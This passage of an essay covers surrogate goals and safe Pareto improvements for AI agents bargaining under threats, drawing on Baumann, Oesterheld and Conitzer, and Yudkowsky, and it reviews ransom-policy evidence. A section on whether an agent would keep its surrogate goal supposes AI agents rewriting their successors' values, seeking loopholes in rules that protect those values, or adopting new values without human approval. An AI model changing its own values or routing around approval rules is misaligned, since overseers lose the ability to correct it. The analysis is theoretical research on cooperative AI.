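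Oesterheld and colleagues give two reasons to prefer this arrangement to other commitments Bob could make. It doesn't harm Alice, whereas a commitment never to give in would deprive her of the market. It also requires Bob to know very little. With these figures, paying Alice between $27 and $72 to leave his agent alone would make them both better off than an ordinary threat would. But to find that range, Bob would have to estimate how often his agent would give in, how often Alice would follow through and what the market was worth to her. To set up the surrogate goal, he mainly needs to know that burning $100 costs Alice about as much as spending it.

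### When nobody is making a threat

An agent with a surrogate goal may pursue it even when nobody is making threats. Baumann chose a platinum sphere as the object of the goal because such spheres don't occur naturally. The one he described would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, so nobody will make it by accident, and the agent can ignore the goal until someone makes a threat. He suggested making the object even more specific, for example by giving it a certain temperature or a complicated, irregular shape.

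Burnt money is a riskier surrogate goal in this respect, because Bob's agent might spend his advertising budget on campaigns he does not want. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that an agent might waste resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest against capitalism.

Baumann's more elegant solution is a dormant surrogate goal, which becomes active only when someone makes a threat. The agent would mind a platinum sphere, or a pile of burning banknotes, only if somebody had created it to carry out a threat.

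An agent with a dormant goal must detect threats reliably, which again raises the problem of telling a threat from an offer of trade. Suppose a supplier tells Bob's agent that it will scrap a custom-made order unless the agent pays its asking price. The supplier would lose money by scrapping the goods, as Alice would by burning her $100, but it may have no other use for them. An agent that took this for a surrogate threat might overpay in an ordinary negotiation. An agent that was too slow to recognise threats would ignore some surrogate threats, giving threateners a reason to go back to ordinary ones.

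### Keeping the surrogate separate

A surrogate goal also fails if the threatener can attack it and the real goal with the same act. Baumann's example is "prevent murder". A death threat against the woman would threaten both that goal and her life, so adopting the goal would give the extortionist more leverage without protecting her. Bob would make the same mistake if he told his agent to dread all wasteful advertising.

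Even when the two goals are separate, a threatener can still threaten both at once. Alice might announce that she will burn $100 and also run the advertisements, to make the threat as large as possible. Baumann points out that caring more about the surrogate than about the original goal isn't enough to prevent this. He recommends a surrogate goal with no upper limit. For example, the woman could care about the size of the platinum sphere, so that an extortionist who wanted to make a larger threat would threaten to build a bigger sphere.

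The same applies to Bob. Suppose his agent minds the first $100 that Alice burns and is indifferent to anything beyond that. A rival who wants a concession worth $1,000 gains no leverage from burning more than $100, so he has to threaten something Bob really cares about as well. If the agent minds $500 burnt as much as $500 spent on advertisements, the rival can make a larger threat by threatening to burn more money. Stuart Armstrong proposed the opposite approach to large threats, cutting off the agent's utility function at a certain level so that no threat could be worse than that. Baumann mentions this variant but does not compare the two.

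Money has a practical advantage over platinum because the price of platinum depends on mining technology and demand from other buyers, so making a sphere might one day cost much less or much more than making a death threat. The cost of burning $100 stays close to the cost of spending $100. Baumann suggested that if no single surrogate works in every situation, the agent could have a rule that assigns a suitable one to each.

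Several people with related interests also need to coordinate. The woman in Baumann's example may have relatives who don't want her to die, so a threat to her life pressures the whole family. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, a threat to make her platinum sphere pressures only her, and the extortionist may prefer to threaten her life because that pressures more people. If everyone adopts the same surrogate, people may give in to threats that would otherwise not have affected them. Ideally, people's surrogates would be as similar as their real goals. Baumann had no solution for getting independent parties to agree on such a scheme. He also noted that some might do better by departing from it, for instance by choosing an unusual surrogate that few threateners would target.

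### A surrogate outcome that the principal would welcome

Bob could choose a surrogate that he wants, rather than one that is merely harmless to him. For example, he could make his agent averse to Alice giving $100 to his favourite charity. If Bob values a dollar given to the charity as much as a dollar of his own, Alice's executed threats would bring him an average of $15 per threat, and his expected loss would fall from $42 to $27. Baumann calls this turning threats into trade. In the extreme case, the agent would be averse to something close to an ideal world, and a threatener who followed through would have to create it.

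Baumann thought this version seemed "particularly brittle". Unless the goal is dormant, Bob's agent will discourage donations to the charity he supports. This version also works only if Alice regards the donation as a loss. If she likes the charity, she gives up little by following through, so she can make threats more freely.

A commenter on *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggested limiting the interference by making the agent care about a 42.82 cm sphere only in a near-perfect world, which it would regard as terrible if the sphere were in it. The agent could then pursue a near-perfect world without the sphere. The commenter also warned that an AI able to recognise a near-perfect world would have the information needed to identify the worst possible one.

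Armstrong had a more drastic construction, which Baumann quotes. It assigns a payoff of 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to another and 0 to everything else. An agent that maximises this function aims for the first outcome. If an error flips the sign, the agent aims for the second, which is also excellent. The construction needs some assumptions about which gambles between outcomes the agent can create, and it leaves the agent with no interest in anything except these two outcomes. But it shows that the worst outcome by an agent's own standards doesn't have to be bad for anyone.

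### Would the agent keep its surrogate goal?

Yudkowsky rejected the patch because an AI designing a successor would have reason to drop it. The AI does want to stop anyone from writing the string of characters on paper, but it can work out that people would write it only because its own utility function singles it out. The simplest way to keep the string from being written is to leave *W* out of the successor's utility function. Yudkowsky calls a utility function that includes *W* not reflectively consistent, which means roughly that an agent with these goals would choose not to keep them.

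Deleting the surrogate goal would not obviously help Bob's agent, because Alice would go back to threatening advertisements, which the agent minds just as much. As Baumann recognised, it would do better to repeat Bob's trick and give its successor a new surrogate goal. The successor might dread Alice shredding $100 worth of her own stock, and would then have the same reason to build another successor with a third surrogate. Bob doesn't care which of her own possessions Alice destroys, but Alice would have to keep track of what his agent currently dreads. If she couldn't, she would still know that it minded advertisements and could threaten those instead.

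Yudkowsky proposed "a patch to the patch": choose an event that people don't otherwise care about but that occasionally happens anyway. The agent then has a reason to keep the goal, because a successor without it would let those natural cases happen. The goal needs a low enough weight that the agent spends only a little effort on preventing them. This proposal conflicts with Baumann's advice to choose something that never happens naturally. It also seems incompatible with a dormant goal, since an agent that minds only what threateners do has no natural cases to prevent. Burnt money might suit the proposal better than platinum spheres, because banknotes sometimes burn in accidents. But the agent would keep the goal only if preventing those accidents mattered more to it than escaping surrogate threats.

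Baumann did not think the objection was insurmountable, and gave two replies. The first was that the agent could commit to keeping its new values, perhaps by caring about the commitment for its own sake. He admitted that it wasn't clear how to implement this. Blocking all changes to the utility function might be a mistake, since the agent could later discover another good reason to change it.

A narrower rule could protect only the surrogate goal. One commenter objected that the agent would then look for the nearest option the rule allowed. It might change how it makes decisions so that extortion no longer works on it, or shut itself down if it feared surrogate threats enough. Another comment suggested choosing a surrogate that is about as hard to bring about as the things the principal most wants to avoid, so that the agent would shut itself down only in roughly the situations where the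 principal's real preferences would also justify it.

Rules against changing goals can also prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI from changing its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans.

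Baumann's other reply was to replace the surrogate goal with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows whichever overall policy would be best, judged in advance, instead of choosing the best action in each situation. An updateless version of Bob's agent would care only about Bob's real interests, so it would have no surrogate goal to delete. If Alice threatened to burn her money, the agent would know that this could not hurt Bob, but it would still give in as often as to an ordinary threat, because agents with that policy face threats of burnt money instead of the advertisements that other agents face.

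This reply works only if the agent keeps to the policy even when Alice has the matches in hand and refusing would save Bob's market without Bob losing anything. DiGiovanni treats resolving to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment, but sets aside the debate over whether such agents need commitments in the usual sense.

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the problem in their formal model by assuming that delegates cannot make further commitments or delegate to anyone else. This assumption is reasonable for a commission working under a contract, but harder to defend for an AI system that can write its successor's code.

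## Changing the game so that no party ends up worse off

With a surrogate goal, Bob's agent gives in to threats as often as before, but the threats it refuses no longer hurt him. Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised this idea in a short paper in 2021 and a fuller version in 2022. In their method, principals change the game their delegates play so that the delegates bargain as they would have anyway, but conflict does less damage.

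### The Demand Game in full

The dispute over the desert is their main example, which they call the Demand Game. Each country makes two choices: whether to raise an army, and whether to demand the desert. A country without an army makes its demand by sending only its leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, refrain | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, refrain |
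|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: no army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: no army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which explains the payoffs of 5. If neither has an army and both demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1. The other payoffs for two unarmed countries are the same as those for two armed ones.

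Because disarming is strictly dominated, both commissions will arm if the parliaments just tell them to do their best, and they may end up at war.

The parliaments can instead give their commissions two new instructions. The first is to raise no army. The second is to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. For example, each parliament could pay its commission according to this table:

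| | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: no army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: no army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The second instruction is needed even though an unarmed clash is harmless. Without it, both commissions would always demand the desert, because a clash would give their country 1 and yielding would give it 0. Each country would then get 1. A country that would have won the desert and got 2 without the plan would therefore have a reason to reject it.

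With both instructions, the commissions face the same choice as before under different names. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. Rescaling means multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number and adding a constant. Here, relabelling "army, demand" as "no army, demand" and "army, refrain" as "no army, refrain" turns the armed part of the old game into the new one without any rescaling.

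Suppose the commissions play the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each demands the desert with probability 1/4. If they play the new game in the same way, the countries' real payoffs are as follows:

| What the commissions do | Chance | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | 1/16 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 3/16 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 3/16 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
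| Neither demands | 9/16 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.75, 0.75** | **1, 1** |

The commissions still clash one time in sixteen, and each country wins the desert as often as before, so the whole gain comes from replacing the war with a harmless clash.

### Why each instruction depends on the other

Aliceland would be reckless to give these instructions regardless of what Bobbesia did. Bobbesia could arm and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. It could also cheat less obviously by disarming but telling its commission to act on the real payoffs. That commission would always demand the desert, and Aliceland's commission would always yield because it would still dread a clash. Bobbesia would then get 2 and Aliceland 0.

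Each parliament therefore makes its instructions conditional on the other's. In a program game, both can submit the same program, which plays the new game if the other program is identical and otherwise sends an army to demand the desert. A country that submits a different program faces that army and can get at most 0, so neither gains by switching if the commissions would otherwise have averaged 0.75 each.

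Unlike the older one-line programs, this one can tell the delegate to play a particular game as well as possible, without the parliament having to know how the delegate will do that. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can support any improvement of this kind as an equilibrium, as long as each party's default payoff is at least as high as the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. Two countries without programs could sign a joint contract that takes effect only once both have signed.

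### Comparing two games without probabilities

The parliaments could also average 1 each by ordering both commissions to arm and refrain. But a parliament will agree to that only if it expects no better from its own commission. Suppose Bobbesia's commission is known for toughness, and there is an 80% chance that it alone demands the desert, a 5% chance of war and a 15% chance that neither side makes a demand. Bobbesia then expects 1.6 by default, so it would lose by agreeing to mutual restraint. Under the new instructions, Bobbesia expects 1.8 and Aliceland's average rises from 0 to 0.2.

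Each country gains 4 whenever there would have been a war, and otherwise gets what it would have got anyway. A parliament can see this without knowing how likely war is or whose commission is tougher. That is useful because the parliaments could not work out the game themselves, which is why they appointed commissions. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that there is no generally accepted way to predict which equilibrium players will choose. They mention the equilibrium with probability 1/4 only in a footnote, as one that the symmetry of this game might suggest.

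In their definition, *G* is the original game and *H* is a game that the principals could tell their delegates to play instead. *H* may omit some of the actions in *G* and may give the delegates different payoffs. Π(*G*) and Π(*H*) are the outcomes the delegates would reach in each game, and the principals may be unable to predict either. *H* is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on *G* if every principal is certain to like Π(*H*) at least as much as Π(*G*), judged by the principals' own payoffs. It is a strict SPI if there is also some chance that a principal will be better off.

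"Safe" means that no party can end up worse off than it would have been under the default. Under the new instructions, Aliceland may still lose the desert and get 0, but only if it would have lost the desert anyway. A change that raised everyone's average payoff would not be safe if it could still leave someone worse off in a particular case.

Showing that *H* is an SPI requires a link between what the delegates would do in *G* and what they would do in *H*. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this link an outcome correspondence. For each outcome of *G*, it lists the outcomes of *H* that could occur if the delegates would have reached that outcome in *G*. In the Demand Game, an armed clash corresponds to an unarmed clash, and a peaceful win for Aliceland with armies corresponds to the same win without them. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that *H* is an SPI exactly when there is a correspondence that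 never maps an outcome of *G* to an outcome of *H* that any principal likes less.

The reasoning applies dominance, this time to the principals' choice. If one option is at least as good in every case and better in some, a principal can choose it without assigning probabilities to the cases.

### The two assumptions

A correspondence is a claim about how delegates behave, so it has to rest on assumptions about them. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two.

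The first assumption is that delegates never take strictly dominated actions, and that removing such an action from a game does not change how they play it. The parliaments can therefore ignore the unarmed actions when they consider what their commissions would do by default. The assumption can fail if the delegates can make commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a player may have good reason to cooperate.

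The second assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games in the same way, once neither game has any dominated actions left. A game can also be isomorphic to itself. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock leaves the payoffs unchanged. If delegates had to respect every relabelling, one who played rock would also have to play paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore require only that play matches under at least one isomorphism. The principals don't need to know which one, because if one isomorphism between two games makes nobody worse off, every isomorphism between them does the same.

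To show that the assumptions are consistent with each other, they imagine that each delegate owns a book of games. Each page describes one game without dominated actions and lists a move for it, and no two games in the book are isomorphic. A delegate facing a new game deletes the dominated actions, finds the matching page, translates the listed move into the new game's labels and plays it. Such delegates satisfy both assumptions whatever moves the books list, including moves that lead to war.

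### Would delegates play the two games alike?

The book shows that delegates could behave this way, but real delegates may have reasons not to. The members of Aliceland's commission know that nobody will die if both leaders demand the desert. Their contract may penalise a clash as heavily as a war, but if they also care about their fellow citizens, a clash would be less bad for them than a war, and the two games would not be isomorphic from their point of view.

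This could make the change unsafe. Suppose Aliceland's commission ignores its contract and acts on the country's real payoffs, while Bobbesia's follows its instructions. Aliceland's commission then always demands, Bobbesia's always yields, and Bobbesia gets 0, compared with an average of 0.75 in the default equilibrium. If both commissions ignored their contracts, both would always demand, and each country would get 1. The danger in this game is that one commission takes its instructions more seriously than the other.

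Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates have no conflicting incentives. The delegates then care only about the contract's payoffs, so knowing that a clash is harmless gives them no reason to act differently. This assumption is more plausible for software that pursues exactly the goal its principal specified than for a commission of patriotic people.

Even delegates who care only about their contracts may respond to the names of the actions. Schelling showed that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Suppose that, by long custom, Bobbesia backs down whenever both countries mobilise, but no such custom applies when only the leaders meet. By default, Aliceland would get 2. In the new game, the leaders might clash, leaving Aliceland with 1, or Aliceland might yield and get 0.

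Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this criticism themselves and reply that any context that affects play should count as part of the description of the game. The assumption then either does not apply, or applies only if the principals carry the context over along with the actions. Their paper sets such context aside. The theorem still holds on this reading, but the parliaments have to judge whether replacing an army with a leader changes anything that matters to their commissions.

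### Drawing inferences from several games

In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study how to combine such assumptions when a principal chooses which game other people will play. The principal might be a friend of the players, or someone designing the rules of a market.

The example uses three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra action that is strictly dominated, and the second is the same game without that action. The third doubles every payoff in the second and adds 4. The first assumption links the first game to the second, and the second assumption links the second to the third. Together, the assumptions imply that the players would do the same thing in the third game as in the first, and both would get more. If the second game were the armed part of the Demand Game, for example, payoffs of −3, 0, 1 and 2 would become −2,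 4, 6 and 8. The players might still crash, but the principal can prefer the third game without knowing how likely a crash is.

Many games and assumptions can be combined into what computer scientists call a binary constraint structure. Each game is an unknown whose possible values are its outcomes, and each assumption limits which outcomes of two games can go together. A solution gives every game an outcome without breaking any of these constraints. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good as the other's in every solution.

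A few simple rules produce new correspondences from old ones. The rule used for the three versions of Chicken chains two correspondences. Another reverses a correspondence. A third combines two correspondences between the same pair of games. If a war in the first game corresponds to outcome A or B in the second under one of them, and to B or C under the other, then it must correspond to B.

The framework also allows for games that are similar but not isomorphic. The 2025 paper compares these two games, in which each player chooses between a high action and a low one:

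| | First game: other plays high | First game: other plays low | Second game: other plays high | Second game: other plays low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player plays high** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **Row player plays low** | 4, 0 | 7, 7 | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

In both games the players do best if both play high, but playing low is less risky. Every change from the first game to the second favours playing high. So it seems reasonable to assume that a player who would play high in the first game would also play high in the second, while a player who would play low in the first might play either in the second. Even under this assumption, the second game is not a safe improvement, because two players who would both have played low in the first game and earned 7 each might now split, one playing high and the other low, and get 1 and 3.

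Combining assumptions can be hard because confirming a claimed improvement requires ruling out every solution in which it makes things worse. If the assumptions can be of any kind, the problem is co-NP-complete, so no method is always fast unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The simple rules can also miss improvements that follow from the assumptions.

For the two assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games, and for the one about high and low actions, the rules derive every conclusion that follows, and they work quickly on any finite list of games. This is because of a property called max-closedness, which means that the outcomes of each game can be ranked so that, whenever two pairs of outcomes are compatible, the pair containing the higher-ranked outcome from each game is compatible too. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not try to predict which equilibrium the players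 will choose, a problem they consider "unsolved and probably unsolvable".

### Finding an improvement

The parliaments also have to find a suitable new game. The 2022 paper shows that deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from the paper's two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. Checking a proposed improvement is fast, but no method can find one quickly in every game unless P = NP.

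The search has two steps. The first, removing the dominated actions, is easy. The second is to match each remaining action to an action in the original game, so that every combination of actions leads to an outcome at least as good for everyone. In the Demand Game, this means matching the two armed actions to the two unarmed ones. A large game may have an enormous number of possible matchings. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the search is as hard as the well-known problem of finding a copy of a small network inside a larger one.

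This is consistent with the 2025 result. The rules give a quick way to compare any two games on a given list, but in the 2022 setting the principals can choose their delegates' payoffs freely, so there are too many possible games to list. The later paper also strengthens the earlier result by showing that it covers every improvement that follows from the two assumptions, not just those provable with the simple rules.

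NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it does not rule out finding SPIs in practice. If a game has *m* actions across both players and *l* of them survive the first step, the search takes at most roughly *m* to the power *l* steps. For the Demand Game that is 8⁴, or 4,096 steps, which is trivial for a computer. With 100 actions and 20 survivors, the bound is 10⁴⁰. The search becomes easy again if the principals can invent token actions and decide what each combination will mean.

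The search can also fail because no suitable match exists. Suppose Aliceland had a second way to send its army to demand the desert, with the same payoffs as the first against an armed neighbour. Three armed actions would then survive the first step, but Aliceland has only two unarmed actions to replace them. The two assumptions would no longer yield a useful SPI without a further assumption that delegates treat duplicate actions as one.

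### Improvements that one party can make alone

In the Demand Game both countries have to change their instructions, whereas a surrogate goal requires only the target to change its delegate. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of SPI unilateral and illustrate it with the Complicated Temptation Game.

Two owners, a manager and a borrower, each deploy a robot. The manager's robot manages a resource that the borrower's robot needs to borrow. Each robot chooses one of two projects. The owners prefer different projects, but the robots are more effective if they work on the same one. The borrower's robot can use the resource as intended or steal as much as possible. The manager's robot can police access tightly or allow it freely.

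Stealing pays the borrower more whatever the manager's robot does, and policing is the manager's best response to theft. By default, then, one robot steals and the other polices. Both owners would be better off if the borrower's robot refrained from stealing and the manager's robot allowed free access. The borrower's payoff comes first:

| | Stealing and policing | No stealing, free access |
|---|---|---|
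| Both robots work on the borrower's favourite | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Both robots work on the manager's favourite | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| The robots work on different projects | 1, 1 | at least 2 each |

The borrower could forbid its robot to steal, and the manager's robot would then stop policing. But this would change the borrower's payoffs from different combinations of projects in a way that rescaling cannot undo. The robots might therefore choose projects differently, and the manager might worry that they would pick the borrower's favourite more often.

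To prevent this, the borrower also tells its robot to value the projects at 4, 2 and 1, as if the theft and policing were still going on. The manager's payoffs all rise by 1, which leaves the structure of the choice unchanged, so the manager's robot can keep its normal goals. Under the two assumptions, the robots then choose the same projects as before, and both owners gain whichever projects those are.

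Bob's surrogate goal works similarly, since he changes only his own agent's goals and Alice still pursues her own interests. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes SPIs as a more rigorous treatment of surrogate goals that is also meant to be more general. The Demand Game illustrates this generality because both sides adopt a dislike of something harmless.

If only the borrower can commit, it might question why it should protect the manager. It could order its robot to work on the borrower's favourite project without stealing. If the manager's robot then chose its best response, the borrower would get 5 every time.

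Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may retaliate instead. They cite the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second person will accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often split the money equally. A sense of fairness can work like a commitment to punish anyone who takes too much. A party that cannot make elaborate commitments may also want a reputation for resisting coercion. It has no such reason to resist SPIs, and would benefit from a reputation for accepting them.

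## The case for refusing threats instead

A surrogate goal leaves Alice with her average profit of $27 per threat. The rival view is that Bob should take that profit away by having his agent never give in. If Alice knows this, a threat wins her nothing, and if she follows through half the time, it loses her an average of $50. She does better to leave Bob alone, and then nobody runs advertisements, burns money or gives up a market.

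### Binding oneself to refuse

According to the argument from commitment, a target can gain by giving up the ability to give in to a threat. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and his house buyer gave up that freedom. A law against paying ransoms, for example, takes the decision away from a frightened family.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Some decision theorists think a rational agent can refuse threats without a surrogate goal. If Bob's agent judged each threat on its own, it would give in, because refusing is worse for Bob on average, and Alice would keep making threats. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best overall, so it refuses if a policy of refusing would deter Alice from making threats.

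Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, reaches much the same conclusion. An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a reasoning process that others can predict, and considers how their predictions would change if the output were different. Alice's decision to threaten depends on what she predicts the agent will do, so when the agent decides whether to refuse, it considers the threats that refusing would prevent.

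*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies this kind of reasoning to agents that know each other's source code. Two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, getting 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One of them will agree only to a deal in which it defects once while the other always cooperates, which gives it 14 and the other 9. The other agent would get 1 more by accepting than from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because otherwise "agents with knowledge of your source code will offer you only this bargain". His general rule is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share, which he notes rules out giving in to blackmail.

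Baumann, however, used updateless decision theory to support giving in to surrogate threats as often as to ordinary ones. The two conclusions depend on different guesses about threateners. Refusing is the better policy if threateners stay away from agents that refuse, but redirecting the harm may be better if many of them would make threats and carry them out anyway. To choose the policy with the best results, an updateless agent still has to find out how threateners behave.

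### Refusing just often enough

Flat refusal is wasteful when two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose one agent in the four-round game thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks the first agent should get 11 and it should get 13. Yudkowsky suggested that they could settle on 10 for the first agent and 11 for the second. Both would get more than the 8 they would get from constant defection, but less than under either idea of fairness, so neither gains from holding a self-serving one.

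A commenter proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each agent gets what the other thinks it deserves, here 11 and 12. Another objected that an agent could then lower its opponent's payoff without lowering its own, just by claiming that the opponent deserved less. Under Yudkowsky's version, an agent that makes such a claim always loses at least a little itself. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, formalizes the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

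These compromises are not available when the other side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. Yudkowsky's later solution, which he presented in a work of fiction, was the policy that critics of commitment races recommend: accept at random, just rarely enough that the demand doesn't pay. With $10 to divide and $5 as the fair share, the chance of accepting a demand for *D* is slightly below 5/*D*:

| Demand | Chance of conceding is just under | Demander's average is just under | Other person's average is just under |
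|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

Someone who refused every demand above $5 would get nothing in any of these cases. The chance of conceding can fall slightly further below the threshold as demands grow, so that a greedy demand does worse than a modest one. The refusals are meant to discourage exaggeration, not to take revenge, so a person who sincerely thinks $6 is fair loses almost nothing by asking for it.

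Some conflict remains, because a person who insists on $6 will go without a deal slightly more than one time in six. The waste can be worse in Chicken. Suppose Aliceland thinks mutual restraint is fair, which would give each country 1, but Bobbesia's army is marching and cannot turn back. If Aliceland yields with probability *p*, Bobbesia averages 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3. This is below 1 only if *p* is below 4/5, so Aliceland has to fight more than one time in five. It then averages about −0.6, whereas yielding would give it 0. If war would give Bobbesia −100 instead of −3, fighting about one time in a hundred would be enough.

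In Alice's case, the fair outcome is that she makes no threat and gets nothing. If Bob's agent concedes with probability *p* and Alice follows through on half of the refusals, she makes an average of 60*p* − 50(1 − *p*) dollars per threat. This is negative when *p* is below about 45%, so the agent could concede to four threats in ten without making them profitable. But if Alice is only bluffing, she loses nothing when the agent refuses, so any chance of a concession makes the threat worthwhile. The agent therefore needs to know how often she follows through and what the market is worth to her. If it has no idea, refusing every time is the only policy that is sure not to reward her.

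### Threats that refusal does not prevent

A threatener may have committed to carrying out its threat before learning the target's policy. Defenders of refusal reply that the target should refuse this threatener too, since people would otherwise build threateners that cannot back down. That is a good reason to refuse if refusing discourages future threats, but the threatener will still carry out the present one.

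A threatener may also misjudge the target. Suppose nine agents in ten always give in, the tenth always refuses, and Alice can't tell them apart. She gains an average of 0.9 × $60 − 0.1 × $50 = $49 per threat, so she threatens them all. Refusing doesn't protect the tenth agent from threats, and its principal suffers every threat that Alice carries out.

Baumann's main worry was that threateners would punish refusal. He used "threatener-hostile" for measures that make threats less attractive, such as a firm commitment never to give in or an intrinsic desire to punish extortionists. A policy of refusing costs Alice her $27, so she might try to discourage Bob's agent from adopting it, whereas a surrogate goal need not cost her anything.

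An agent committed to ignoring threats could ignore this threat of punishment too. Alice might still carry it out, to deter other people from giving their agents the same policy. Baumann did not consider the danger of punishment a decisive objection, and thought threatener-hostile measures might still prove valuable.

He suggested adopting the surrogate goal before deciding whether to refuse threats. To deter the agent from adopting a policy of refusal, Alice has to threaten something it cares about while it is deciding. Without a surrogate goal, that would be something like the advertisements. If the agent already has the goal of avoiding burnt money, she can threaten to burn money instead, which wouldn't harm Bob. This order helps only if the agent itself decides whether to refuse threats. If Bob decides, Alice has to put pressure on him, and he doesn't care about her money.

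### The evidence from ransoms

Governments have tried refusing kidnappers' demands. In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a reporter that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and the kidnappers murdered both diplomats hours later. According to Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Nixon's answer became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

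The best statistical case for refusing is in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The paper compares three overlapping groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. It estimates how kidnappers' successes in negotiation affected later kidnappings, using a model that treats kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can shift at certain dates. In 2001–2013, these successes encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. Over 1978–2013, the figure was between 26% and 57%.

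Stated policies differed more than practice did. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases with American hostages and 23.8% of cases with hostages from ransom-paying countries. The American policy binds only the US government and does not stop families, employers or other governments from paying. The US government also broke its own rule in the 1980s, when it secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon.

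Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation in 1972, doubts that refusal has deterred many kidnappers. Some don't know about the policy, some don't believe it, and some want publicity or a human shield, which they get whether or not anyone pays. RAND's early research found little connection between governments' policies and later kidnappings. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one, both kidnapped in 1970. Uruguay refused to release prisoners, but kidnappings continued there too.

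In Argentina the government refused to make concessions, so the guerrillas started kidnapping business executives instead of officials. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Refusal may have protected officials, but partly by moving the danger to people whose employers would pay. Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations has done more to reduce kidnapping than any policy on concessions.

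New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons, and the study found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and its number of hostages. But the policy seemed to matter a great deal after capture. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American ones. *Held Hostage* (2015), a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Jenkins attributes part of this gap to the groups' particular hatred of the United States.

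The findings conflict less than they seem to. Americans could top the list of hostages because so many of them live and work abroad, even if refusing had prevented many kidnappings. Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time. But after 2001, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to capture than Americans or Britons. That could have raised the number of European hostages whatever their governments did.

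Jenkins admits that he is on "soft ground", but finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. The two claims are nearly the same, since each implies that conceding leads to more kidnappings than refusing. The size of the difference is still disputed, as is whether it justifies the deaths of hostages whom a ransom might have saved.

Later research has not settled this. An overview by Good Authority, a political science site, describes the same split between several think tanks that doubt refusal deters hostage-taking and a small academic literature finding that concessions can encourage it. Davis and Wilner (2022), in *Paying terrorist ransoms*, note that payments to terrorist groups have continued despite an international effort to stop them, so universal refusal has not been cleanly tested.

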